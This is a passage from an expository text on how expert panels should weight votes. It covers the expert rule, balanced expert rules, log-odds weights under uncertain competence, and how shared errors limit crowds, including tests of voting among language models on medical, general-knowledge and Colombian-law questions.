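| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.08 |

When most members are close to guessing, their log-odds are close to zero and one good member easily outweighs them all, but when most are very good, a few of them together outweigh even the best. Berend and Sapir conclude that the expert rule is far more likely than simple majority to be optimal for every value of α, especially in larger groups, but this holds only when the panel is large enough. In a panel of five, simple majority is more likely to be optimal when α is above about 1.8, which means an average competence above 0.82.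 The result therefore supports the expert rule more strongly for small panels of mostly weak judges than for small panels of specialists.

### Balanced expert rules

When the competence of five members is drawn from a uniform distribution, the rule most likely to be optimal has weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. It belongs to a family called *balanced expert rules*. The rule of order k gives k − 2 votes to the best member, one vote to each of the next k − 1 members, and none to the rest, so the best member loses only if every other member with a vote disagrees. For five members, the rule of order 5 has weights 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the rule of order 3 is simple majority among the top three.

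In *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules*, Gradstein and Nitzan (1986) worked out when certain weighted majority rules are optimal. For the weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 to be optimal, members two, three and four together must outweigh the best member and the fifth, and the best member and the fourth together must outweigh members two, three and five.

Competences of 7/12, 8/12, 9/12, 10/12 and 11/12 meet both requirements. These are the average values, ranked from weakest to best, for five members whose competences are drawn uniformly between 1/2 and 1. Their odds of being right, from the best member down, are 11, 5, 3, 2 and 1.4. Multiplied together, the odds of members two, three and four come to 30, against 15.4 for the best and the fifth. The best and the fourth have combined odds of 22, against 21 for the other three. With weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, from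 best to weakest, the panel is right 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% under the expert rule and 90.7% under simple majority.

Moving from order k to order k + 1 gives one more colleague a vote, and it changes the decision only when the best member and the newcomer vote against all of members two to k. Including the newcomer therefore improves accuracy if the best member's odds times the newcomer's exceed the product of the odds of members two to k. In the example, the fourth member passes this test, by 22 to 15, and the fifth fails it, by 15.4 to 30. Berend and colleagues prove that accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls as the order increases, so a group that knows its members' competences can add colleagues one at a time and stop when the next one fails the test.

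A rule can be close to the best rule without often being the best itself. Suppose members' log-odds of being right are exponentially distributed. In a panel of n, the rule that lets the others overrule the best member only when they all agree is then n − 2 times less likely to be optimal than the expert rule, a result that surprised Sapir. The overruling rule is optimal only when the best member has less weight than all the others combined, but the best and weakest members together outweigh the rest. This range is narrow, with a width of twice the weakest member's weight.

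### Why both probabilities shrink in larger panels

As panels grow, both the expert rule and simple majority become less likely to be optimal, partly because there are more possible weighted majority rules. There are 7 for five members, 135 for seven and 172,958 for nine.

The expert rule is optimal when one member's log-odds exceed the sum of everyone else's. Sapir assumes that log-odds follow an exponential distribution. A given member's log-odds exceed a particular colleague's with probability ½. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, any excess follows the same distribution, so it exceeds a second colleague's log-odds with probability ½ again, and so on for all n − 1 colleagues. Any of the n members could be the one who outweighs the rest, so the expert rule is optimal with probability n/2^(n − 1). That is 75% for three members, 31% for five and 2% for ten.

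As a panel grows, the combined weight that its best member has to outweigh rises faster than the best member's own weight. If members' weights, which are their log-odds of being right, average 1 (equivalent to a competence of 0.73), the best member of a panel of ten has an average weight of 2.9 and the other nine have 7.1 between them. In a panel of a hundred, the figures are 5.2 and 94.8.

The probability that simple majority is optimal falls even faster. In a panel of eleven, simple majority is optimal only if the six weakest members together outweigh the five strongest. With the same exponential distribution, the five strongest have an average combined weight of 8.7 and the six weakest 2.3. By Sapir's formulas, the expert rule is optimal for about one such panel in a hundred, and simple majority for about one in a hundred million.

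*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* shows that if competence is uniformly distributed among n members, the probability that the expert rule is optimal is roughly 2n × 0.386^(n − 1). For ten members this is about 0.4%. Berend and Sapir (2001), in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information*, found a similar exponential decline for many other distributions.

There are exceptions. Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, constructed a distribution of competence for which the expert rule becomes almost certain to be optimal as the group grows. Its outliers are so extreme that the best member usually outweighs everyone else combined. But the distribution also implies that more than one member in five errs less than once in 10⁴³ decisions, so the result has little relevance to human panels.

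It is easier to imagine cases that favour simple majority. If nine out of ten potential members had exactly the same competence, perhaps because they had the same training, a panel of five would consist entirely of equals 59% of the time, and simple majority would be optimal at least that often. The probability that simple majority is optimal also eventually falls towards zero as panels grow, unless all members are equally competent. The advantage of the expert rule in these calculations depends on competence being spread out.

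### Being optimal and being accurate on average

Berend and Sapir warn in several papers that these probabilities do not show which rule is more accurate. The probabilities depend on the most awkward patterns of votes, such as the best member against everyone else, and a rule that goes wrong only in such cases may still be right nearly all the time.

When each member's competence is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between ½ and 1, the expert rule's average accuracy is ½ + n/(2(n + 1)), the expected competence of the best of n members. Simple majority is on average as accurate as it would be if every member had competence 0.75, the mean of the distribution, because the draws are independent.

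| Members | Average accuracy, expert rule | Average accuracy, simple majority | Probability that the expert rule is optimal | Probability that simple majority is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 91.7% | 89.6% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| 9 | 95.0% | 95.1% | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 11 | 95.8% | 96.6% | 0.002 | below 0.00001 |

In panels of three, five or seven, the expert rule is on average one to three percentage points more accurate than simple majority. With nine members, simple majority is slightly more accurate. With eleven, its lead is almost one percentage point, although the expert rule is still more than 500 times as likely to be optimal. These averages assume that the group always identifies its best member correctly.

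## The case for equal votes when competence is uncertain

A group can use the expert rule only if it knows who its best member is. With nine members whose competences are spread uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the expert rule is about as accurate as simple majority, but a member picked at random is right only 75% of the time. Equal votes are therefore a way to decide when members may differ in competence but nobody knows who is better.

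### Weights for members of unknown competence

Uncertainty about competence changes the optimal weights in a simple way, as long as the group has one decision to make, errors are independent, and learning about one member's competence would reveal nothing about another's. Write p̄ for a member's expected competence, the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely each is. As before, let A be the members who vote "present" and B those who vote "absent". The probability of these votes if the disease is present is now an average over everything the competences might be:

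P(votes | present) = E[Π p_i (over A) × Π (1 − p_i) (over B)] = Π p̄_i (over A) × Π (1 − p̄_i) (over B)

The second step holds because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The rest of the derivation is the same as for known competences, with p̄ in place of p. The optimal weight is therefore ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)), the log-odds of expected competence.

A voter's weight should be the log-odds of their expected competence. Averaging the possible log-odds instead gives too much weight to people who might be brilliant. Take a doctor who is equally likely to have a competence of 0.99 or 0.6. Expected competence is 0.795, so the right weight is 1.36. The two possible log-odds are 4.60 and 0.41, which average 2.50. With that weight, the doctor would outvote six colleagues at 0.6, whose combined weight is 2.43. But if all six disagree with the doctor, the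 odds are almost 3 to 1 that they are right. Despite the chance of a 0.99 competence, the doctor errs 20.5% of the time overall, and nearly all of those errors occur when the true competence is 0.6.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that a group which weights its members by expected competence is, on average, exactly as accurate as it calculates. Suppose a panel rates two seniors at 0.9 and three juniors at 0.6. If those ratings are correct averages, the panel will be right 92.7% of the time, however widely the members' true competence varies around them.

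The panel would still do better if it knew the true values. Bai and colleagues show that the loss is at most

(1 − a) × [1 − Π (1 − δ_i/(2(1 − p̄_i)))],

where a is the accuracy the panel calculates and δ_i is the furthest that member i's competence can lie from its average. If every competence on this panel may be off by up to 0.05, the formula limits the loss to 3.9 percentage points. The worst case for this panel, in which each competence sits at one end of its range or the other, costs 1.3 points. Moderate uncertainty is therefore no reason to give up weighting if the ratings are right on average.

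Ratings that are wrong on average can do more damage. Bai and colleagues find in their numerical examples that overrating a member tends to be worse than underrating one. If the same panel underrates one senior at 0.6, the other senior decides alone and accuracy falls by 2.7 points. In the earlier example, where the panel believed a junior to be right 99% of the time, overrating lowered accuracy by 21 points.

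### When nothing distinguishes the members

If a group has no information that distinguishes its members, every member has the same expected competence and so gets the same weight. Simple majority is then the optimal rule, as long as expected competence is above one half. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) call simple majority the only reasonable rule for a group that knows nothing about its experts.

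Under the theorem, the best weights for two seniors and three juniors are unequal, but those weights help only if they go to the right people. Suppose the panel knows that two members are right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6, but not which is which. If it assigns the weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 at random, it is right 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for equal votes. Even if one double vote goes to a senior and the other to a junior, accuracy is 87.3%, slightly lower than with equal votes.

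Average competence above one half is not always enough for the argument to hold. Uncertainty about the members' competence must also be independent, or there must at least be some assurance that they are not all bad together. Suppose five doctors trained at the same school. With probability 0.75 the school is good and each has a competence of 0.7, and with probability 0.25 it taught them something false and each has a competence of 0.1. Their average competence is 0.55, but when all five agree, they are wrong 54% of the time, because badly taught doctors are much more likely to be unanimous.

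The case for equal votes also depends on the group making a single decision. Over a series of decisions, members who were indistinguishable at first build up different records, and the group can start to tell them apart.

### How well a short record ranks people

The obvious way to find the best member is to see who has been right most often. Over ten cases, this works poorly. The table compares a member whose competence is 0.7 with one whose competence is 0.6, when both judge the same number of cases and their errors are independent:

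| Cases each | Better member scores higher | Tie | Worse member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.5% | 16.6% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

After ten cases, the worse member is ahead almost a quarter of the time. Finding the best of many candidates is harder still, because any of them may have a lucky run. Suppose a hospital has ten doctors, one with a competence of 0.8 and nine with 0.6. If it knew which doctor was best, it would be right 80% of the time by following that doctor, and 77.5% of the time by taking a simple majority of all ten, with a coin toss for ties. If it instead follows whoever scored highest on ten past cases, choosing at random among those tied for first, it picks the best doctor only 45% of the time and is right 68.9% of the time. That is about 11 points lower than if it knew the best doctor, and almost 9 points lower than with a simple majority.

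The top scorer's record also makes that doctor look much more competent than they are. In this example the highest score averages 8.7 out of ten, so the hospital would expect to be right about 87% of the time, but it will be right only about 69% of the time. The guarantee that Bai and colleagues prove does not cover such ratings, because doctors who score 87% are not right 87% of the time on average.

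The problem shrinks with more data. After about 40 cases each, the top scorer is a better guide than a simple majority, and after 100 the hospital finds the best doctor more than 99% of the time. The number of cases needed depends on how much better the best doctor is than the others, which the hospital does not know in advance.

### From a record to a weight

A group can use each member's record to set the weight of their vote, instead of following only the top scorer. The simplest method puts the share of correct answers into the log-odds formula as if it were the true competence, but a perfect record then gets an infinite weight. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) points out that when there are few cases with known answers, this can happen to experts of any competence below 1. Among the ten doctors, there is a 15% chance that at least one gets all ten cases right.

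For very short records of this kind, Berend and Kontorovich propose the weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the share of past cases that the member got right. This weight can never exceed one half, so a lucky streak cannot let one person outvote a large group. The cap also prevents the group from making full use of an outstanding member. Suppose someone who is right 99% of the time disagrees with five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The five win by 0.5 to 0.49, although the odds are 13 to 1 that the expert is right. Such cases are rare enough that the overall loss of accuracy seems modest. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that when competences are known, the loss from these linear weights never exceeds 6.25 percentage points.

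When records are long, the log-odds of p̂ work well as weights. By Berend and Kontorovich's formula, about 86,000 past cases from a doctor with competence 0.9 and 21,000 from a doctor with competence 0.6 are enough to be 95% sure that every weight on a panel of five is within 0.1 of its true value. That guarantee is cautious, and the usual normal approximation suggests that about 5,600 cases per doctor would be enough. Few hospital panels have judged even that many cases together. But many sets of weights produce the same rule, so a panel can usually find the right rule with far fewer cases than it needs to estimate the weights accurately.

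Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five experts to see how many cases per expert it takes before the log-odds of raw scores work better than linear weights. It took about 13 when they picked the competences for which linear weights do worst. They were surprised that it took about 60 when they drew competences uniformly between 0 and 1.

#### Why the best rule depends on a prior

No way of using members' records is best for every set of true competences. If all members are equally good, differences between their records are due to chance, and any rule that lets those differences change a decision does worse than equal votes. A group with one member who is far better than the rest does best if it happens to follow that member from the start, since any rule that waits for evidence does worse. The group does not know which situation it is in, and a frequentist analysis cannot settle which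 rule is best overall, because it measures each rule's performance separately for each set of true competences without assuming that some sets are more likely than others.

A Bayesian analysis can, because it starts with a prior, a view of which competences are likely. Berend and Kontorovich use the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A member who has been right in k of m cases should then get the weight

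ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

In effect, the group adds α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to everyone's record. Someone with k successes in m trials has an expected competence of (α + k)/(α + β + m), so the formula is also the log-odds of expected competence from the start of this section.

The table compares the raw log-odds with Bayesian weights under two priors. The first treats every competence between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second expects a newcomer to be right 60% of the time and gives that expectation as much influence as ten cases:

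| Record | Raw log-odds | Bayesian weight, α = 1, β = 1 | Bayesian weight, α = 6, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | none | 0 | 0.41 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 1.39 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1.93 |

With little evidence, the Bayesian rule keeps weights close to their starting values, and with a lot of evidence the weights approach the log-odds of true competence. If competences really do follow the prior, no other way of using the record, including ignoring it and giving everyone an equal vote, is more accurate on average. But the rule depends on a reasonable prior, and Berend and Kontorovich were unable to calculate how often the rule errs.

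### Past votes without an answer key

A group often has a record of how its members voted but never finds out who was right. Grofman and Feld suggested in 1983 that such a group could rate members by how often they agreed with the majority. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues point out in *Beyond Condorcet* that this method can undermine itself, because it derives unequal weights by assuming that the majority was right, and the weighted vote may then contradict that majority.

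To solve this, they start with some set of ratings and calculate how likely each option is to have been right on each past issue. They then re-rate each member by the average probability that the member's votes were correct, and use the new ratings to recalculate those probabilities, repeating until the results stop changing. This procedure is an example of the EM algorithm, a standard statistical method for problems with missing data, where the missing data are the right answers.

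Baharad and colleagues give an example with five simulated voters whose competences are 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92. On ten issues, a simple majority is right six times. The last voter is right all ten times but agrees with the majority only on the six issues it gets right, and so starts with a rating of 0.6. The second voter, who is right on six issues, starts at 0.8. Weights based on these first ratings give the same ten decisions as simple majority, including the four wrong ones. After further rounds, the last voter's rating rises to 0.91 and the second voter's falls to 0.65. The fourth voter, who is nearly always wrong, ends at 0.18 and so gets a negative weight. The final weights give the right answer on all ten issues.

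In larger simulations, Baharad and colleagues drew competences from the whole range between 0 and 1, requiring only that a unanimous vote be right more often than wrong. Simple majority was right about 69% of the time, whether there were five voters or 500. With a large group and a record of 100 issues, the repeated method was right about 94% of the time.

Most of the remaining errors occurred when the procedure mistook members who were usually wrong for members who were usually right, or the reverse, and so got every issue wrong at once. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, because reversing both the answers and the judgments of who is competent explains the votes equally well. A group can rule it out if it has good reason to think that its members are better than chance on average, which it also needs to justify equal votes. The method also relies heavily on independence, because members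 who make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look competent.

### Members who judge one another

People who have worked together may have a view of one another's ability. One approach has everyone rate everyone else and gives more weight to ratings from people who are themselves highly rated, much as a search engine ranks pages by the links they receive. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study a simpler arrangement that resembles a scientific conference, where reviewers vote on a paper and a senior "judge" decides how much each vote counts.

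In their simulations the judge is fallible and rates experts by how often they agree with the judge's own opinions. A judge of competence p_j therefore rates an expert of competence p_e at

p_j × p_e + (1 − p_j) × (1 − p_e).

A judge at 0.6 rates an expert at 0.9 as only 0.58, and an expert at 0.6 as 0.52. These ratings are far too low, but they are in the right order, as they always are if the judge is better than chance. Because only the relative size of the weights matters, the right order can be enough to improve decisions a lot. In one example, five experts have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule is to follow the expert at 0.9, which gives 90% accuracy, while simple majority gives 82%. The weights chosen by the judge at 0.6 give 89.8%. To arrive at exactly the best rule, the judge would need a competence above 0.962, which is higher than any of the experts'.

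This result depends on a favourable assumption, because the model assumes the judge knows the exact long-run rate of agreement. In practice, a judge with a competence of 0.6 would have to compare votes on about 200 cases to have a 90% chance of seeing the expert at 0.9 agree with them more often than an expert at 0.6. If the correct answers were known, ten cases would be enough.

Adding more judges does not solve this problem. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that the average of several judges' weights is optimal if the judges' errors cancel out, meaning that the geometric mean of their estimated odds equals the true odds, but they say it is unclear when to expect this. The errors do not cancel out in their own model, because every imperfect judge who is better than chance underrates good experts, so the judges' average does too. When they drew everyone's competence uniformly between about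 one half and 1, adding one judge raised the accuracy of a panel of five from 89.7% to 93.6%, and using ten judges raised it only to 93.7%.

A judge who is worse than chance gives negative weights to the good experts and positive weights to the bad ones. Abramowitz and colleagues also asked whether a group should take one member off the panel to serve as judge. With uniformly distributed competence, this helped only if nobody could be worse than chance. If some members could be, the group nearly always did better when everyone voted with equal weight. When competence clustered around a typical value or high competence was rare, appointing one judge often helped despite the lost vote.

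### Noisy weights in large groups

In a very large group, the reliability of a simple majority depends mainly on whether average competence is above one half. Romaniega Sancho treats voters' competences as independent draws from a distribution. As the group grows, the majority becomes certain to be right if the distribution's mean is above one half, and certain to be wrong if it is below. Romaniega Sancho considers a mean of exactly one half the natural starting point for someone with no evidence about voters, and in that case the majority does not become reliable.

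Weighted voting can work in a group whose average competence is too low for simple majority, even if the weights contain errors. Romaniega Sancho adds a random error to the bounded weights described earlier and proves that the weighted majority still becomes certain to be right under very weak conditions. Some voters must be better than chance, the weights must favour the competent strongly enough, and the errors must be small compared with the range of the weights.

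Such a scheme can tolerate some error in the test that sorts voters. In an electorate where 70% of voters have a competence of 0.4 and 30% have 0.7, equal votes give the wrong option an average lead of two votes per 100 voters, so a large electorate will almost certainly choose it. If the better voters get two votes each, the right option leads by ten. It still leads by about two if the test misclassifies 30% of each group, but if the test misclassifies 40%, the electorate again chooses the wrong option.

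*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* proposes one such test. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue, review one another's questions, and answer a selection that they neither wrote nor reviewed. The paper proves that, whenever competence varies, weights that rise with competence and average one per person give the right option a larger average lead than equal votes do.

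A larger average lead does not guarantee a more accurate decision, however, because concentrating weight on fewer voters also makes the outcome depend more on luck. Among the earlier 100 voters at 0.6 and one at 0.7, giving all the weight to the best voter doubles the right option's average lead from 20% to 40% of the total weight, but accuracy drops from 98% to 70%. The paper acknowledges this limit and relies on simulations to show gains in accuracy for particular weights and distributions. Short tests add further noise. By the paper's rough formula, if weights are based on the square of a test score, the test needs about 80 questions to keep the average distortion to around 0.05.

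### How much a bare ranking is worth

Supporters of unequal votes can reply that complete ignorance is rare, since colleagues often know at least how they rank in competence. Berend and Sapir assume this knowledge when they calculate how often each rule is optimal. One can also ask which single rule is most accurate on average for a group that knows only the ranking.

When only the ranking of competences is known, the best rule for five members with competences uniformly distributed between one half and 1 is the balanced expert rule, with weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. It is right 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the expert rule and 89.6% for simple majority. In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, panels of five from almost the same distribution were right at most 93.7% of the time, with judges who had far more information than a ranking. A correct ranking therefore provides most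 of the benefit of weighting.

Even very weak evidence can justify unequal votes. Suppose three people each start with an expected competence of 0.6, under the prior with α = 6 and β = 4. They have judged one case, and only the first person got it right. The first person now has a weight of 0.56, and the others have 0.18 each, so the group should follow the first person even if both others disagree. This gives the group a 63.6% chance of being right, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote.

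That result depends on a prior under which competence varies a lot between people. If the group is confident that everyone's competence is close to 0.6, with a prior worth 100 cases instead of ten, the weights after the same case are 0.42 and 0.38, and a majority vote is still best. Simple majority can be optimal even when the weights differ. In a panel of five with expected competences of 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, each member has a different weight, but the three weakest together outweigh the two strongest, so simple majority is optimal.

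A ranking also has to be reliable. If the ranking of the five members is no better than random, voting with the weights 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 gives the right answer only 84.4% of the time, five percentage points below simple majority. A panel that has a perfect ranking with probability x, and a random one otherwise, gains from these weights only if x is above about 0.6. Colleagues who have seen each other handle hundreds of cases with known outcomes may well rank each other that reliably, but a committee that ranks its members by seniority or confidence may not.

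Supporters of unequal votes are right that any trustworthy evidence about competence has some value, and that a group that discounts its evidence properly should not expect to lose by using it. But equal votes are better for groups that take short records at face value, as the hospital did when it followed its top scorer. They also suit small groups whose members are hard to tell apart, because the best weights then usually give the same result as simple majority. In a large electorate whose average competence is safely above one half, the choice makes little difference as long as errors are independent, because a simple majority is already right almost every time.

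## What shared errors do to each rule

The jury theorem and the log-odds weights both assume that members err independently. If members tend to err on the same questions, ten votes for an option may be little better evidence than one, and adding members can stop improving the group's accuracy long before the group becomes reliable.

### Where shared errors come from

Members may rely on the same source, such as a misleading laboratory report or an AI system. They may also have had the same training or follow a respected colleague. Some questions also mislead people who have never met, as when a rare disease looks exactly like a common one.

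Shared errors are easier to measure in language models than in people, because researchers can give hundreds of models the same thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of strong models may be less diverse than it looks.

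With only two options, members who err on the same question always give the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often their errors coincide. One way to model this is to assume an opinion leader. Each member copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is as competent as the members, the correlation between any two members' votes is π². (A correlation of 0 means that the votes are unrelated once the right option is given, and 1 means that they are identical.)

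When the leader is wrong, a member whose own competence is p votes correctly with probability p(1 − π). A very large crowd can overcome the leader's mistake only if this probability is more than one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.6 the limit is one sixth. An unlimited crowd is always right below that limit, but above it the crowd is right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time. The correlation at the limit is only 0.03, so dependence that would be hard to notice in a committee's records can make the jury theorem's conclusion fail.

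Misleading questions have a similar effect even when members don't copy each other. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each member is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Errors are independent on any given question. A large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

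### When log-odds weights choose wrongly

On the medical panel with a senior doctor at 0.8 and four juniors at 0.6, the log-odds weights let the juniors overrule the senior if all four disagree with him or her. But suppose the juniors all repeat the same radiologist's report, which is right 60% of the time. Their four votes express only one opinion, with odds of 1.5 to 1, but the weighted rule counts it four times and arrives at odds of about 5 to 1. Because the juniors always agree, they always win, so the panel is right 60% of the time, compared with 80% under the expert rule.

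The weighted rule can do worse than following the senior even if the juniors copy the report only occasionally. With independent errors, letting the four juniors overrule the senior raises accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and this gain disappears if they copy the report in more than about one case in 38. If they copy it in one case in five, the weighted rule is right 76.4% of the time and simple majority 72.1%, both worse than following the senior.

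Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs so that errors may be correlated within a bloc but are independent between blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and gives the bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one voter. Juniors who always repeat the same report would have a combined weight of 0.41 against the senior's 1.39. The method is still a good approximation if correlations between blocs are weak, but the group has to know which voters belong to which bloc.

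Dependence can also help a group. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three members is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability r, independently. If r is 0.9, each member's competence is 0.6, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% if errors were independent. A unanimous vote must be wrong, since one member always is. The group therefore does best to follow a two-to-one majority but choose the opposite of a unanimous vote, a rule that no set of positive weights can produce. This raises its accuracy to 82%.

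They then combine three such groups, with independent errors between groups. A simple majority of all nine members is right 88.6% of the time, while a majority vote within each group followed by a majority of the three group decisions is right 90.5% of the time. If r is 0.75, every member has a competence of 0.5 and so a log-odds weight of zero, yet the two-stage vote is right 59% of the time. The example shows that individual competences are not enough to determine the best rule, or even whether the votes contain any information, although few real committees have a member who is guaranteed to be wrong.

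### How accurate an unlimited crowd can be

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared errors with a one-factor model. On each question, every member has a hidden score

Z = √r · U + √(1 − r) · V.

All members share the same U, but each has their own V. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can think of U as how easy the question is for everybody, and V as a member's own luck or insight. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two members' hidden scores.

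A member errs when Z falls below a threshold, which must be Φ⁻¹(1 − a) for every member to have competence a. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so 30% of draws fall below Φ⁻¹(0.3).

Once U has a particular value u, the remaining errors are independent, and each member errs with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − √r · u)/√(1 − r)).

In an unlimited crowd, this is also the share of members who err. The majority is wrong when the share exceeds one half, which happens when u is below Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r. The probability of drawing such a u is the crowd's error rate:

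Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r).

For a = 0.7 and r = 0.3, Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524 and √0.3 is 0.548. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.957, and Φ(−0.957) is 0.169. The crowd's accuracy therefore can't exceed about 83%, so one member who is right 85% of the time does better than a crowd of any size. For a = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the limit is about 71%.

| Hidden correlation r | Crowd's limit, a = 0.6 | Crowd's limit, a = 0.7 | Crowd's limit, a = 0.8 |
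|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 71.4% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 67.8% | 83.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 77.1% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Shared errors hurt groups of weak judges most. When members' errors are correlated at r = 0.1, a crowd whose members are each right 80% of the time is still almost always right, but a crowd whose members are each right 60% of the time is less accurate than one member who is right 80% of the time.

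The correlation between members' actual errors is lower than r. For a = 0.7 and r = 0.3 it is about 0.18, so a member errs 43% of the time when a given colleague has erred, compared with 30% overall. This correlation alone does not determine the crowd's limit. In the example with one misleading question in five, members also have a competence of 0.7 and their errors have a correlation of 0.19, but the limit is 80%. If members at 0.7 copy an equally competent leader 43% of the time, the correlation is again about 0.18, but the limit is only 70%. The limit depends on the questions where many members err at once, which correlations between pairs of members do not measure.

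Even when the errors of every pair of members are uncorrelated, the accuracy of a majority vote can vary widely. Suppose three members each err 30% of the time, and any two err together 9% of the time, as they would if they were independent. If the three never all err together, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the third member errs whenever the other two do, the majority is right 91% of the time. With full independence, the figure is 78.4%.

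Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all members are wrong together at a rate β, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Among 67 language models answering 330 mathematics problems, β was 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a one-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems that every language model got wrong, and Chen puts the plausible range at 1.7 to 3.4 times.

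Turkmen and colleagues had found that a version of their model with a separate correlation for each pair matched the number of simultaneous errors well, but they tested it only on true-or-false questions and pools of 12 or 13 models. Chen found that the gap widened with the size of the pool. The one-factor formula is therefore useful for illustrating why crowds stop improving, but its result is not a precise forecast.

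### Why the most accurate members need not form the best panel

Turkmen and colleagues prove that when errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate candidates. Their proof adds random noise to a better member's votes until they are exactly as reliable as a worse member's. A group can therefore do anything with the better member's votes that it could do with the worse member's.

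This argument fails when errors are shared, because a noisy copy of one member's vote no longer has the same relation to the other votes. If three members are each right 85% of the time and always agree, their panel is also right 85% of the time. Three independent members who are each right only 80% of the time are right 89.6% of the time under simple majority.

Turkmen and colleagues tested this with 12 language models on medical questions they had converted to true-or-false form. Their method builds a panel by adding whichever model provides the most new information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. The two most accurate models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, were both from OpenAI. The third most accurate, also from OpenAI, scored 80.4%, but the best third member for the panel was Qwen3-235b, a model from a different company that scored 77.4%. A panel of five chosen by this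 method was right 83.7% of the time, while a panel of the five most accurate models was right 83.0% of the time, about the same as the best model alone.

Choosing models mainly for being different worked badly. A method that heavily penalised overlap picked GPT-4.1-nano, which was 66.8% accurate, as the third member. A five-model panel built this way was right 82.7% of the time even with the best available method of combining votes, and 78.0% with simple majority. The useful candidates were nearly as good as the best model and made different mistakes.

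For the better panels, Turkmen and colleagues looked up which answer had more often been right in past data for each possible pattern of votes, rather than simply using log-odds weights. This accounts for shared errors automatically, but the number of patterns doubles with each new member. Five members have 32 patterns and 13 members have 8,192, many of which hardly ever occur in the data. On general-knowledge questions, the method's accuracy peaked at 85.9% with six models and fell to 82.9% with all 13, worse than the best single model.

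### Votes among language models compared with the best model

In these tests, letting every available model vote was less accurate than using the best one. The table combines the results of Turkmen and colleagues with a test on Colombian law:

| Test | Best single model | Simple majority of all models | Log-odds weighted vote of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models | 82.9% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
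| General knowledge, 13 models | 84.9% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | not tested |

For the medical questions, the one-factor formula predicts an accuracy close to what the simple majority achieved. The models' average accuracy of 74.6% and average hidden correlation of 0.55 imply a limit of 81.4%. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes equally competent members, and the models' accuracies ranged from 66% to 83%.

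In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a legal test of 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no one could tell from the votes which one.

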